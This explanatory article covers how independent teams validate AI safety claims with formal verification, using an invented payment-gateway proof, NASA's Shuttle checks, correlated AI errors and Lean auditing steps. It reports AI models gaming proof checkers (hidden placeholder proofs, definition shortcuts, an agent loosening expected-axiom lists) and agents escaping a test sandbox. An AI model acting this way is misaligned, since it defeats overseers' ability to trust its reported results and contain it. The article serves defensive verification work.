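# Independent validation of AI safety claims with standard verification software

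## What the developer hands over and what the validation team must decide

In independent validation of AI safety claims, a validation team separate from the developer decides whether the evidence for an AI system's safety is sound. A safety claim is a developer's assertion that a system will not do a specified harmful thing under stated conditions. For example, a developer might claim that an agent cannot spend more than its budget, or that a program that reads files from strangers cannot crash with a memory error. The validation team may have no reason to trust the developer's engineers or the AI model that did much of the engineers' work.

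Many published claims about AI safety are broad. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) includes among them claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, that a mitigation is adequate, or that the remaining risk is limited. Auditors can examine such claims by reading internal documents and running their own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for this kind of outside scrutiny so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". Some claims, though, come with evidence that a computer can check. The developer, or an AI system working for the developer, writes the claim and the argument for it in a language with exact rules. A specification, model, program or proof in such a language is called a formal artefact.

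Proof is worth the effort because a safety claim covers every run of a system, while tests cover only the runs that somebody tried. Kang and Kim (2026) explain this in terms of logic in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. One example is enough to establish that a program has an exploit. Logicians call this a Σ₁ statement, one of the form "there is a case such that". The claim that a program has no exploit is a Π₁ statement, one about all cases. When the cases are unlimited, no finite list of passed tests can establish it, but a proof can, because it covers all of them together. Kang and Kim cite an incident from July 2026, when agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model got out of an isolated test environment and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The environment had passed OpenAI's testing and validation, but the agents combined vulnerabilities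 that nobody had known about.

### An invented payment gateway

In this invented example, an AI agent pays a small firm's bills but cannot move money itself. It sends each request to a gateway, an ordinary program that holds the bank credentials and keeps a running total t, in pounds, of what it has approved that day. The total starts each day at 0. When the agent requests an amount a, the gateway approves the payment only if t + a ≤ 100, and then adds a to t. Otherwise it refuses and leaves t unchanged. The developer's safety claim is that a day's payments never exceed £100.

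To let a computer check this, the developer writes a specification, the formal statement of the property the system should have. Here, the property is that t ≤ 100 after any finite sequence of requests. The developer also writes a model, a mathematical description of the system. The gateway's model contains only the starting value of t and the rule for updating it, with no bank, network or clock. The proof must then derive the specification from the model by steps that the rules of a logic allow.

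A proof by induction is sufficient. It establishes that a property holds throughout a process by showing that the property holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

1. At the start of the day t = 0, which is within the limit.
2. Suppose that t is at most 100 and a request for a arrives. If t + a ≤ 100, the gateway approves, and the new total is t + a, which the gateway has just found to be at most 100. If t + a is more than 100, the gateway refuses, and the total remains what it was, at most 100.

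So the total is within the limit after one request, hence after two, and hence after any number.

The argument does not depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds whether the agent is careful, confused, or following instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice. This is much of the reason for proving things about a gateway. The agent is an enormous neural network, and proving that it will never ask for too much would be far harder.

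Researchers have designed real systems like this. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must attach to every action a proof that the action respects an agreed contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof before carrying out the action. One worked example is a payment ledger with a budget B, where a new payment of up to q may go ahead only if q plus the amount already reserved is at most B. This is the same test as the gateway's, with different variable names. Unlike the gateway, the ledger reserves the money before asking the payment provider to issue the payment. If it recorded the payment only when the receipt came back, some spending would go uncounted in the meantime.

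Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a hand-over on an industrial scale. In a project with the company Theorem, Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The specification was that a program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a testing tool normally feeds machine-generated input into a library. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes and rely on a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Anyone who uses a library on another processor or through another entry point needs a further argument that the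 properties still hold.

### Standard verification software

Software counts as standard here if it is general-purpose, unrelated projects already depend on it, and a validation team can obtain and run it without the developer's help. If the developer wrote a checker just for this purpose, the team would have to validate that too. Five families of tools matter most.

- A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs, and which checks the proofs.
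- A SAT solver takes a formula about true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none.
- An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers, arrays and other kinds of data.
- A model checker explores the states that a model can reach and looks for one that violates the specification.
- A neural network verifier tries to establish that a network's output stays within given bounds for every input in a given range.

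Most of these tools could handle the gateway. An SMT solver would prove the second step of the induction by searching for numbers t and a such that the gateway approves the request and the new total is above 100, and finding that none exist. If the agent may request only positive whole pounds, t can take just 101 values, and a model checker could check every one. A neural network verifier would not apply, since the gateway contains no neural network.

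Designers of AI agents already use several of these tools on less trivial rules. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a guard of about 300 lines of code refuses a transaction from an AI agent's wallet unless the SMT solver Z3 proves that it keeps to a spending policy. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes an AI business agent constrained by fixed rules, including a cap on advertising of $5,000 a week. The paper expresses the rules in TLA+, a specification language, and model checking went through about 174 million states, 7.6 million of them distinct.

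Proof assistants have the longest record on large software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that its developers proved correct in Rocq. According to *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026), Amazon's cloud business uses Lean to model the core of Cedar, its system for deciding who may access what. Subramanian's MIT lecture notes, *Lean* (2026), report that this model exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The notes also contain a toy version of such a system, with a proof that one "deny" anywhere in a list of policies always produces a refusal. The proof uses induction on the list of policies, much as the gateway proof uses induction on the sequence of requests.

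A proof assistant is a large program, and most of it helps people find proofs. The kernel is the part that checks whether a proof follows the rules of the logic. The Lean manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks proofs. Everything the surrounding automation produces must pass this kernel, so a bug in the automation does not undermine the result. Subramanian puts Lean's reference kernel at about 8,000 lines of code, which is short enough for a few people to read.

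### Hard to find, easy to check

Finding a proof means searching for the right intermediate facts and the right order for them, and most attempts fail. Once a complete proof exists in a formal language, checking it means confirming that a rule permits each step. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this to checking a solved puzzle. Evidence that is much easier to check than to find is called a certificate. Cryptographers have long used certificates, and Subramanian presents Lean as the same arrangement, in which a small trusted program checks a proof produced by a search of any complexity.

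Checking a proof can take far less time than producing it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours producing a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth external force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that translating the proof into Lean and checking it there took a further 17 hours. A validation team that receives the finished translation would need less time than that, because it would not have to repeat the laborious work of translating.

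The asymmetry lets a team accept work from an author it does not trust. Anyone can check a completed sudoku by looking at the rows, columns and boxes, whoever filled it in. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a formal proof requires trust only in the checker, not in the reasoning of the model that wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore does not matter if a language model hallucinates while writing proofs, since the checker will reject invalid ones and the model can try again. He considers it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. A validation team should want evidence that this is true of the particular checker it uses. But a checker is a small program that stays the same from one proof to the next, so it is far easier to investigate than the honesty of an AI model.

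A rejected proof carries much less information than an accepted one. If the developer of the gateway makes a slip in the second step of the induction, Lean will reject the proof even though the gateway never approves more than £100. A long search that finds no proof doesn't show that none exists, either. Kang and Kim prove a general result for problems that no algorithm can decide in every case. If a computable generator of candidates, however well trained, is combined with a perfect checker and can try only a limited number of candidates, its "yes" is always right but its "no" is wrong for infinitely many problems. A validation team can therefore reject a safety claim for lack of proof without having found that the system is dangerous.

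### Verification and validation

An accepted proof provides verification but not validation, a distinction software engineers have long made. In 1984 the engineer Barry Boehm separated the two with a pair of questions, which *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* phrases as "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. The standard on the subject from IEEE (2004), the engineers' professional body, makes much the same distinction, defining verification by conformity to requirements and validation by fitness for the intended use.

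Lean can verify whether t ≤ 100 follows from the gateway's model, but validation means deciding whether that was the right thing to prove. Suppose the firm's owner wanted to be sure that a hijacked agent could not do more than £100 of damage overnight. The gateway resets t at midnight, so an agent could spend £100 at 11:59 pm and another £100 at 12:01 am. It would stay within the specification on both days, and the owner would lose £200 overnight. The proof is correct and the developer's claim about a day's payments is true, but they don't establish the overnight limit the owner wanted.

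This kind of mismatch can also occur outside payments. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how a tool for proving inequalities might produce a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. Subramanian calls this danger specification risk and notes that no kernel can remove it, because a kernel checks only whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement is what anyone meant. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift toward specification as AI takes over writing proofs. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), the part of the job that humans must still do is to make sure the formal statement is the one people had in mind.

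Practitioners use "verification" and "validation" more loosely than Boehm did. Most of the procedure in the Lean manual's chapter "Validating a Lean Proof", for example, is verification in Boehm's sense. But the chapter also stresses the difference between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. A validation team has to deal with both questions.

### What the gateway leaves to decide

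The developer hands over the specification, the model and the proof, and reports that Lean has accepted everything. Somebody should run the check again, and the validation team must decide who. A close colleague of the developer may share the developer's assumptions and interest in a quick approval. The team must also decide how to run the check so that nothing in the developer's files can interfere with the result, which tool to use, and what reason they have to trust it, since proof checkers have bugs like other programs.

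The validation team must also decide whether the proved statement, t ≤ 100, means the same as "a day's payments never exceed £100". It may not if the bank adds a fee to each payment, or if the agent can request a negative amount as a refund. The team must then decide whether the program the firm runs behaves like the model. The model handles requests one at a time, but a real gateway may receive two requests for £40 at the same instant, when t is 60. If it tests both before updating the total, it will approve both, and £140 will leave the account that day even though the proof of the £100 limit contains no errors.

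## Why a separate team should repeat the check

If the gateway's developer runs Lean again on the same files, Lean will accept the proof again, and nobody will learn much. A second check is more useful if the person doing it might notice something the developer overlooked and is free to report it. Software engineers call this independence, and they define the term more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

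### Three kinds of independence

IEEE sets out the three-part definition in the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, its standard for verification and validation. IEEE (2025) has since revised the standard.

- Technical independence means that the people who check the system took no part in developing it. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it. They also use their own tools, or test any tools they share with the developer.
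- Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, which decides what to examine, how and when. They can report what they find without the developer's approval.
- Financial independence means that somebody outside the development organisation controls their budget, so the developer cannot end an awkward investigation by moving the money elsewhere.

If the gateway's developer asks a colleague from another department to check the proof, the colleague has some technical independence but works for the same management on the same budget. A consultant hired by the firm that will use the gateway could have all three kinds of independence, but would lose some technical independence by starting with a long briefing from the developer. If the developer assumes that every payment is a positive amount, the consultant may well leave the briefing with the same assumption.

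IEEE grades five common arrangements by how much of each kind they preserve.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical: a separate organisation does the checking | rigorous | rigorous | rigorous |
| Modified: the checkers report to the company that manages the whole project | rigorous | conditional | rigorous |
| Integrated: a separate organisation works side by side with the developers | conditional | rigorous | rigorous |
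| Internal: other staff of the developer do the checking | conditional | conditional | conditional |
| Embedded: staff of the developer work alongside the developers and check that they follow procedures | minimal | minimal | minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical arrangement where a fault could cause deaths or great financial loss. An advantage of the internal arrangement is that the checkers already know the system.

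### NASA's separate checkers

The loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986 led to several inquiries into NASA's safety practices, including those for software, which had not caused the accident. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), an audit panel found in 1988 that IBM both wrote the Shuttle's software and carried out its "independent" validation, with some checks by NASA's Johnson Space Center. That May, NASA assigned the independent checking to another company, Intermetrics.

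By 1992 NASA wanted to stop spending $3.2 million a year on outside checks of the Space Shuttle's flight software, arguing that the developers' own procedures had matured. A committee chaired by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson advised against it. The outside checkers had written or prompted 37 error reports, and 12 of the errors were of the most serious class, which could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Four of these 12 arose between IBM's primary flight software and Rockwell's backup software, and one of the four could have shut down all the main engines.

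NASA's permanent programme for independent verification and validation, established in 1993 and now based in Fairmont, West Virginia, looks for defects in software on which safety or the success of a mission depends. Each year NASA selects its riskiest software projects for this review, according to SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a summary of a report by the agency's inspector general. NASA reports that the programme closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects in the 2022 fiscal year.

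### The argument for a second check

The case for giving a developer's proof to a separate validation team has three premises.

1. Developers have interests and blind spots that lead them to miss flaws in their own work.
2. A separate team makes different mistakes, so it will catch much of what the developer missed.
3. Repeating the check costs little beside producing the proof.

If all three are true, a second check buys a lot of confidence for its price. They are not equally secure.

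The Shuttle's history is good evidence of blind spots. The committee thought IBM and Rockwell had competent and conscientious staff, but each company had reason to concentrate on its own components, and serious errors survived at the interface between their programs. The evidence about interests is weaker, because the committee feared that peer pressure or the wish to protect an organisation might silence objections but had found no case of this. Separate checkers may also make developers more careful. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* records that the US Air Force told the committee that the mere presence of a capable team gives developers an incentive to work carefully.

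AI models also overlook errors in their own work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), twelve language models judged their own and each other's solutions. They tended to accept wrong solutions that were their own or came from a model of the same family. Checking across families helped most, especially for strong reasoning models. A model's approval of a specification it wrote is therefore weak evidence that the specification is correct.

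### Do separate teams make different mistakes?

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* directly tested the premise that separate teams make different mistakes. Engineers had proposed making software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and taking the majority's answer. The method depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

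Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same requirements and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared their output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

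Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. A preliminary analysis found all the shared faults at both universities, so physical separation had not prevented them. Most of the programs were more reliable than the students had estimated, so the students were not overconfident.

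Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had tested only one small application. They concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs drew the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

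Using another company's tool often made no difference to which tests a program failed. In 87 of the 158 pairs where the programs came from different coding tools and each had failed at least once, both failed on exactly the same tests. Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a group of three that took a majority vote failed 131 times.

### What shared mistakes cost

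A short calculation shows how much protection a validation team loses when it shares the developer's mistakes. Suppose the developer misses a given flaw with probability p, and the team also misses it with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between the two misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the team misses exactly what the developer misses. By the definition of correlation,

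ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

and therefore

P(both miss) = p² + ρ·p(1 − p).

Suppose each check misses the flaw with probability p = 0.1. If the misses are independent, both checks miss it with probability p² = 0.01. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, that probability rises to p² + 0.5 × p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055.

The developer misses 100 of every 1,000 flaws. An independent team would miss 10 of those 100, while a team whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the developer's would miss 55. The two teams are equally skilled, since each misses a tenth of all flaws, but the second is less useful because more of its misses are flaws the developer also missed. It would still catch 45 of the developer's 100 misses.

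### When both sides use the same AI model

A developer and a validation team might use the same AI model to look for flaws in a specification. They could then have little technical independence, even if they fully satisfied the managerial and financial parts of IEEE's definition.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much protection is lost when programs written by models don't fail independently. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by majority vote. Groups of three solutions achieved 43% of the improvement they would have achieved if their failures had been independent. The figure was 27% when all three solutions came from the same model.

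Nogueira and colleagues also tried varying the instructions, for example by asking for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. This had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed, so a validation team that gives the developer's model a new prompt should not count the result as an independent check. The correlation was also stronger on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what a problem allows. This is a problem for checking safety claims, because a gateway like the one in the example is likely to fail on unusual inputs.

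Switching to another company's model only partly helps. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but models from different companies also agreed considerably.

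Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports a correlation that can be used in the formula above. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs. The table applies these values to a developer and a separate team that each miss a tenth of all flaws.

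| Correlation between misses | Probability that both miss a flaw | Flaws the team also misses, out of 100 the developer missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.010 | 10 |
| 0.16 (Kohli's least correlated pair) | 0.024 | 24 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's average) | 0.045 | 45 |
| 0.50 | 0.055 | 55 |
| 0.60 (Kohli's most correlated pair) | 0.064 | 64 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 0.100 | 100 |

These rows are only illustrations, because judging sentences is a different task from finding flaws in a specification, and Kohli's models were wrong about a third of the time, not a tenth. But the differences between the pairs suggest that a team should choose its model carefully, ideally after measuring how often it makes the same mistakes as the developer's model.

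Adding more models soon stops helping. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. For Kohli's nine judges this gives 2.2, and adding more judges at the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The corresponding figures for people were between 4.0 and 5.8 over three sets of questions, which is a reason to keep people on the validation team.

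Kohli also found that the best single judge did as well as the whole panel or better. This matters less for validation, because nobody should settle a safety claim by majority vote, and one well-founded objection is enough to reopen it. It is more worrying for a validation team that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so none of them dissented from the wrong answer. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

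All these measurements used models older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and it is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weak ones. The two results are compatible because Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while Nogueira and colleagues measured how often two programs failed the same test. The second measure is closer to a validation team's problem, which is whether both reviewers will overlook the same flaw.

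### What a second check costs

A separate team can rerun a proof checker with little effort, even on a proof as large as the Navier–Stokes one, because the team does not have to search for the proof again. The outside team that checked the Space Shuttle's flight software cost about 3% of what NASA spent on that software each year.

That 3% paid for only a partial second check. When the checking team shrank from 40 people to 24, it gave up nine of its fifteen areas of work. Understanding the system was the expensive part, and IBM estimated that a new employee needed at least two years to understand the Shuttle's software adequately. Distance from the developers was also a drawback, since the Air Force had found that the further a checking team was from their daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them.

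Rerunning the proof checker takes little time or money, but it is the kind of repeat least likely to find anything new. A team that runs the same version of Lean on the same files will almost certainly get the developer's result, including any error in it. Working out whether the proof is about the right thing takes much more effort. To avoid making the same mistakes as the developer, the team has to redo some of the thinking, which requires skilled people and time.

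A separate check can still be worth paying for. The Shuttle committee could not calculate how much risk the checkers removed, so it based its argument on the size of the possible loss. A replacement Shuttle had cost about $2 billion, more than 600 times the checkers' annual budget. A team validating a £100 spending limit could reasonably do much less than one validating a system that could kill people.

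### If a computer has already checked the proof

One might object that all this evidence concerns fallible programmers and language models, whereas a proof assistant applies fixed rules. Its result doesn't depend on career incentives, fatigue, or who wrote the proof. On this view, a second team would add nothing by running the same check again.

The objection is largely right about the steps of the proof. IEEE similarly allows a checking team to skip testing an off-the-shelf tool that has a long history of use, and treats verifying the tool's input data as most important. But for a proof assistant, that data includes the specification and the model, which contain the developer's assumptions. A second team can add three things.

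The separate team's most valuable contribution is its own statement of the claim. The team reads the safety claim in ordinary words and formalises it before looking at the developer's version. It then tries to prove that the developer's statement implies its own. For the gateway, the team might write that the payments leaving the account in a day add up to at most £100. The developer's proof that the running total t stays at or below 100 is valid, but the team would find that t ≤ 100 does not imply its own statement if the agent can request negative amounts. Suppose the agent pays out £100, requests −£50 as a refund, and then pays out another £50. The running total goes from 100 to 50 and back to 100, so it never breaks the limit, but £150 has left the account. If the refund never arrives, the firm has lost the whole £150.

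Knight and Leveson describe an old precedent, a project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues in which two independent specifications were written in a formal language and compared mathematically before any programming began. The comparison exposed faults in the specifications. They contrast this project with an experiment in which one author wrote three specifications in three languages, and the independence was "syntactic only". A validation team that only translates the developer's specification from Lean into Rocq would also have only syntactic independence.

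The team can also build the proof and everything it depends on from source files on its own machine. This guards against a false or mistaken report that Lean accepted the proof, and against leftover files on the developer's computer that affected the result. Finally, the team can choose its own tools, such as an external checker, which is a separately written program that re-checks the exported proof. One checker may not share a bug in the other, although both can also fail together.

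If the kernel works and the statement is the right one, the second run only confirms what was already true. A separate team also doesn't help with a mistake that both sides take from the same source. Ron and colleagues traced some of their shared failures to an ambiguity in the requirements that every agent had received. Similarly, if the developer and the validation team both read "a day's payments" as those between one midnight and the next, their separately written specifications will match, but neither will protect the owner who wanted a limit on overnight losses. And if the team accepts the developer's model of a gateway that handles one request at a time, it will confirm the £100 limit without considering two requests that arrive together.

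## How a validation team re-checks a proof, step by step

The gateway's developer sends the validation team a folder of Lean files and reports that Lean accepted the proof. How strictly the team needs to check the files depends on what could be wrong with them. A few quick checks will probably reveal an honest mistake, but they may miss a deliberate attempt to get a false claim accepted.

### Honest and malicious proofs

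The Lean manual calls a proof attempt honest if its goal is a valid proof. An honest file and the automation that helped write it may contain mistakes, but the file has no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. The manual calls code malicious if it is designed to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

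The team takes these precautions without assuming that AI models mean harm. Developers often train models by rewarding them when a checker accepts their proofs. A trick that gets a bad proof accepted earns the same reward as a good proof, so a model can learn such tricks without anyone intending it. The extra precautions are wasted on the many AI-written proofs that contain no tricks, but the team can't tell in advance which those are, and strict checking takes little work compared with writing the proof.

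The manual now recommends the strongest check, a tool named comparator, whenever a Lean proof might be malicious. By the manual's definition, that includes any AI-written proof that nobody has reviewed. An earlier edition said that Lean users should need comparator only in high-risk settings, such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large prizes.

### Rebuilding from source

The team begins with the source files that the developer or the AI wrote and ignores any compiled files that came with them. It builds the project in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read and change. Lean files can contain programs that run during the build, and without a sandbox those programs could do anything the user's account allows.

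Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem. He recounts in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he put the code in a sandbox because it could in theory delete all his files. His computer then ran out of memory, and he told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

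The team also pins the versions, using the same releases of Lean and of every library as the developer. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* shows why with a one-line theorem about even numbers. Under Lean 4.35.0, the proof relies on two axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Under Lean 4.36.0, the same file relies on three, because the new release proves an intermediate fact differently. The theorem's meaning hasn't changed, but a team that didn't know which version the developer had used might suspect tampering.

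A successful build means that the kernel accepted each proof, given the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the project. The kernel's check catches wrong steps, unfinished arguments in the theorem itself, and accidental bugs in Lean's automation. It doesn't catch gaps in the earlier theorems or protect against code in the files that interferes with the build.

The number of accepted theorems is also weak evidence that the safety claim has been proved. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examines a session in which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on an open problem about fast multiplication. The model produced 21 theorems that Lean accepted but did not prove the target. The validation team therefore has to identify the one theorem that supports the safety claim and focus the remaining checks on it.

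### Placeholders and axioms

A Lean author who isn't ready to prove something can write the word `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean issues a warning but accepts the statement, and later proofs can use it as if it were established. *SorryDB* (2026), a benchmark built from such gaps in real projects, notes that a plain build is not enough because a file with `sorry` in it compiles without error.

Suppose the gateway's developer proves the £100 limit using a lemma, a smaller theorem that the main proof relies on. The lemma states that one request can't push the total above 100, but its proof is only the placeholder `sorry`. The main theorem's own proof has no gap, so the Lean editor shows its usual two blue ticks beside it, even though the unproved lemma contains all the difficulty.

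The team first searches the source files for `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, and declarations of new axioms. The search takes seconds and finds any that a careless author forgot to remove. It misses placeholders that Lean's automation inserts during the build, because these never appear in the source files.

A better check is the command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name. Lean records every unfinished proof as an axiom called `sorryAx`, and the command lists all the axioms that the theorem depends on, however many lemmas lie in between. A finished proof normally uses no more than three, which are standard in Lean's logic:

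- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as equal after grouping them together.

Any other name on the list needs an explanation. In Lean versions up to 4.28.0, for example, `Lean.trustCompiler` means that compiled code did part of the calculation and the kernel accepted the result without checking it. According to the manual, external checkers can't check such proofs because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

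### The audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs

In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) measured how much difference the axiom list can make. They were testing a way to help small language models search for proofs, partly on PutnamBench, a set of problems from an American undergraduate mathematics competition. The model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B made 128 attempts at each of 659 problems and appeared to solve 44. All 44 proofs compiled, and a scan for `sorry` found nothing.

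Vamshi and Yang then added `#print axioms` to every proof and recompiled it. Nineteen of the 44 proofs depended on `sorryAx`, which left 25. The same check reduced the count from 18 to 10 when the same model wrote whole proofs without the new search method.

The cause was a fault in how Lean handled a command that suggests possible next steps. The command sometimes left a proof unfinished without the usual sign. DeepSeek's researchers had reported that this model exploited the fault in Lean 4.9.0, and Vamshi and Yang found that the exploit still worked in 4.15.0.

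Gusev and Bernal Neira cite the 19 rejected proofs as evidence that models take shortcuts, but the original paper by Vamshi and Yang supports that only narrowly. They applied the same audit to three models on four test sets, and every rejected proof came from this one model on PutnamBench. The rate of 19 in 44 therefore does not estimate how often AI-written proofs contain hidden gaps. The result does show that a proof with a hidden gap can pass both compilation and a text search, and that one extra line of Lean would have exposed the problem.

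### What the list of axioms leaves out

An author can also put an assumption into the theorem itself. If the gateway theorem read "if the total never exceeds 100, then the total never exceeds 100", its proof would be trivial and its list of axioms would show no problem. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a less extreme case, from a project in which AI agents formalised a result from quantum computing. At one stage, the project turned an unproved premise into an explicit condition of the theorem. This was a legitimate way to mark unfinished work, but the automatic audit of axioms couldn't detect it, so other checks and human readers had to.

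Definitions can also hide problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in a research swarm studied by Paglieri and colleagues in 2026, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. The list of axioms did not reveal the shortcut, which changed what the statement meant but left the proof formally valid.

The team should also keep its list of permitted axioms where the author of the proof can't edit it. In the quantum computing project, an agent once loosened the lists of expected axioms so that an incomplete proof would pass. Another audit caught the change fourteen minutes later, and the project's records show no other case.

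### Replaying the compiled proof

During a build, Lean stores theorems and their proofs in compiled files. Code in the project can tamper with Lean's internal records and add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Such a theorem need not depend on any suspicious axiom.

A program called lean4checker reads the stored files and passes their contents through the kernel again. The team should use its `--fresh` option, because otherwise the tool can accept some of the files without checking them. The replay catches theorems that bypassed the kernel, as well as bugs in Lean's bookkeeping, for example when it checks several proofs in parallel.

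The tool has two main weaknesses. It doesn't check that the compiled files have a valid format, so a determined attacker could build a corrupt file that interferes with the tool. It also can't detect whether the project changed how Lean interprets the theorem's statement.

*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, puts every submission through a strict rebuild, an axiom audit and a replay in a fresh kernel. Other projects skip the replay. Mickus and Petkevičius credited three parts of the multiplication project as fully proved, but they relied on the hosting platform's report that the proofs had passed and postponed their own replay. They also found one proof that the kernel accepted in memory but that Lean couldn't store as a compiled file, so a team that receives such a proof has no file to replay until it finds a larger machine.

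### Comparing the theorem with a reference copy

After these checks, the team knows that the developer proved a theorem, but it still has to confirm that the theorem is the one it asked for. Lean lets users define their own notation, so a line that appears to state the £100 limit could mean something else because of a definition hundreds of files away.

The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, wrote a tool for this problem called *Comparator*, for use in competitions where AI systems submit proofs. The validation team writes a reference file, the challenge, containing the theorem it wants proved, with `sorry` in place of a proof. The developer supplies a second file, the solution, containing the same theorem with a real proof. Comparator then works in four stages.

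1. It builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result to a simple format. It avoids loading compiled files, because an attacker could have corrupted them.
2. It checks that the theorem's statement is the same in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
3. It checks that the proof uses no axioms except those on the team's list.
4. It replays the developer's proof through Lean's kernel. If the team has asked for it, a separately written checker called nanoda examines the proof as well.

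The result is reliable only if the team controls the reference file and everything it imports, and does not run the tool from an administrator's account. The team must also not have compiled the developer's files on the same machine beforehand, since code in them could have altered the reference file. A team can easily break this last condition by following the manual in order, because it lists the checks by strictness, with comparator last. A team that wants to run the quick checks first should use a disposable machine for them and start comparator on a clean one.

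### The payment gateway in comparator

For the gateway, the team's reference file could be this short:

```
def step (t a : Nat) : Nat :=
  if t + a ≤ 100 then t + a else t

def total (requests : List Nat) : Nat :=
  requests.foldl step 0

theorem within_limit (requests : List Nat) :
    total requests ≤ 100 := by
  sorry
```

The first definition is the gateway's rule for updating the total `t` when a request for `a` pounds arrives. `Nat` stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The second definition starts from 0 and applies the rule to each request in a list. The theorem is that the total is at most 100 for every list.

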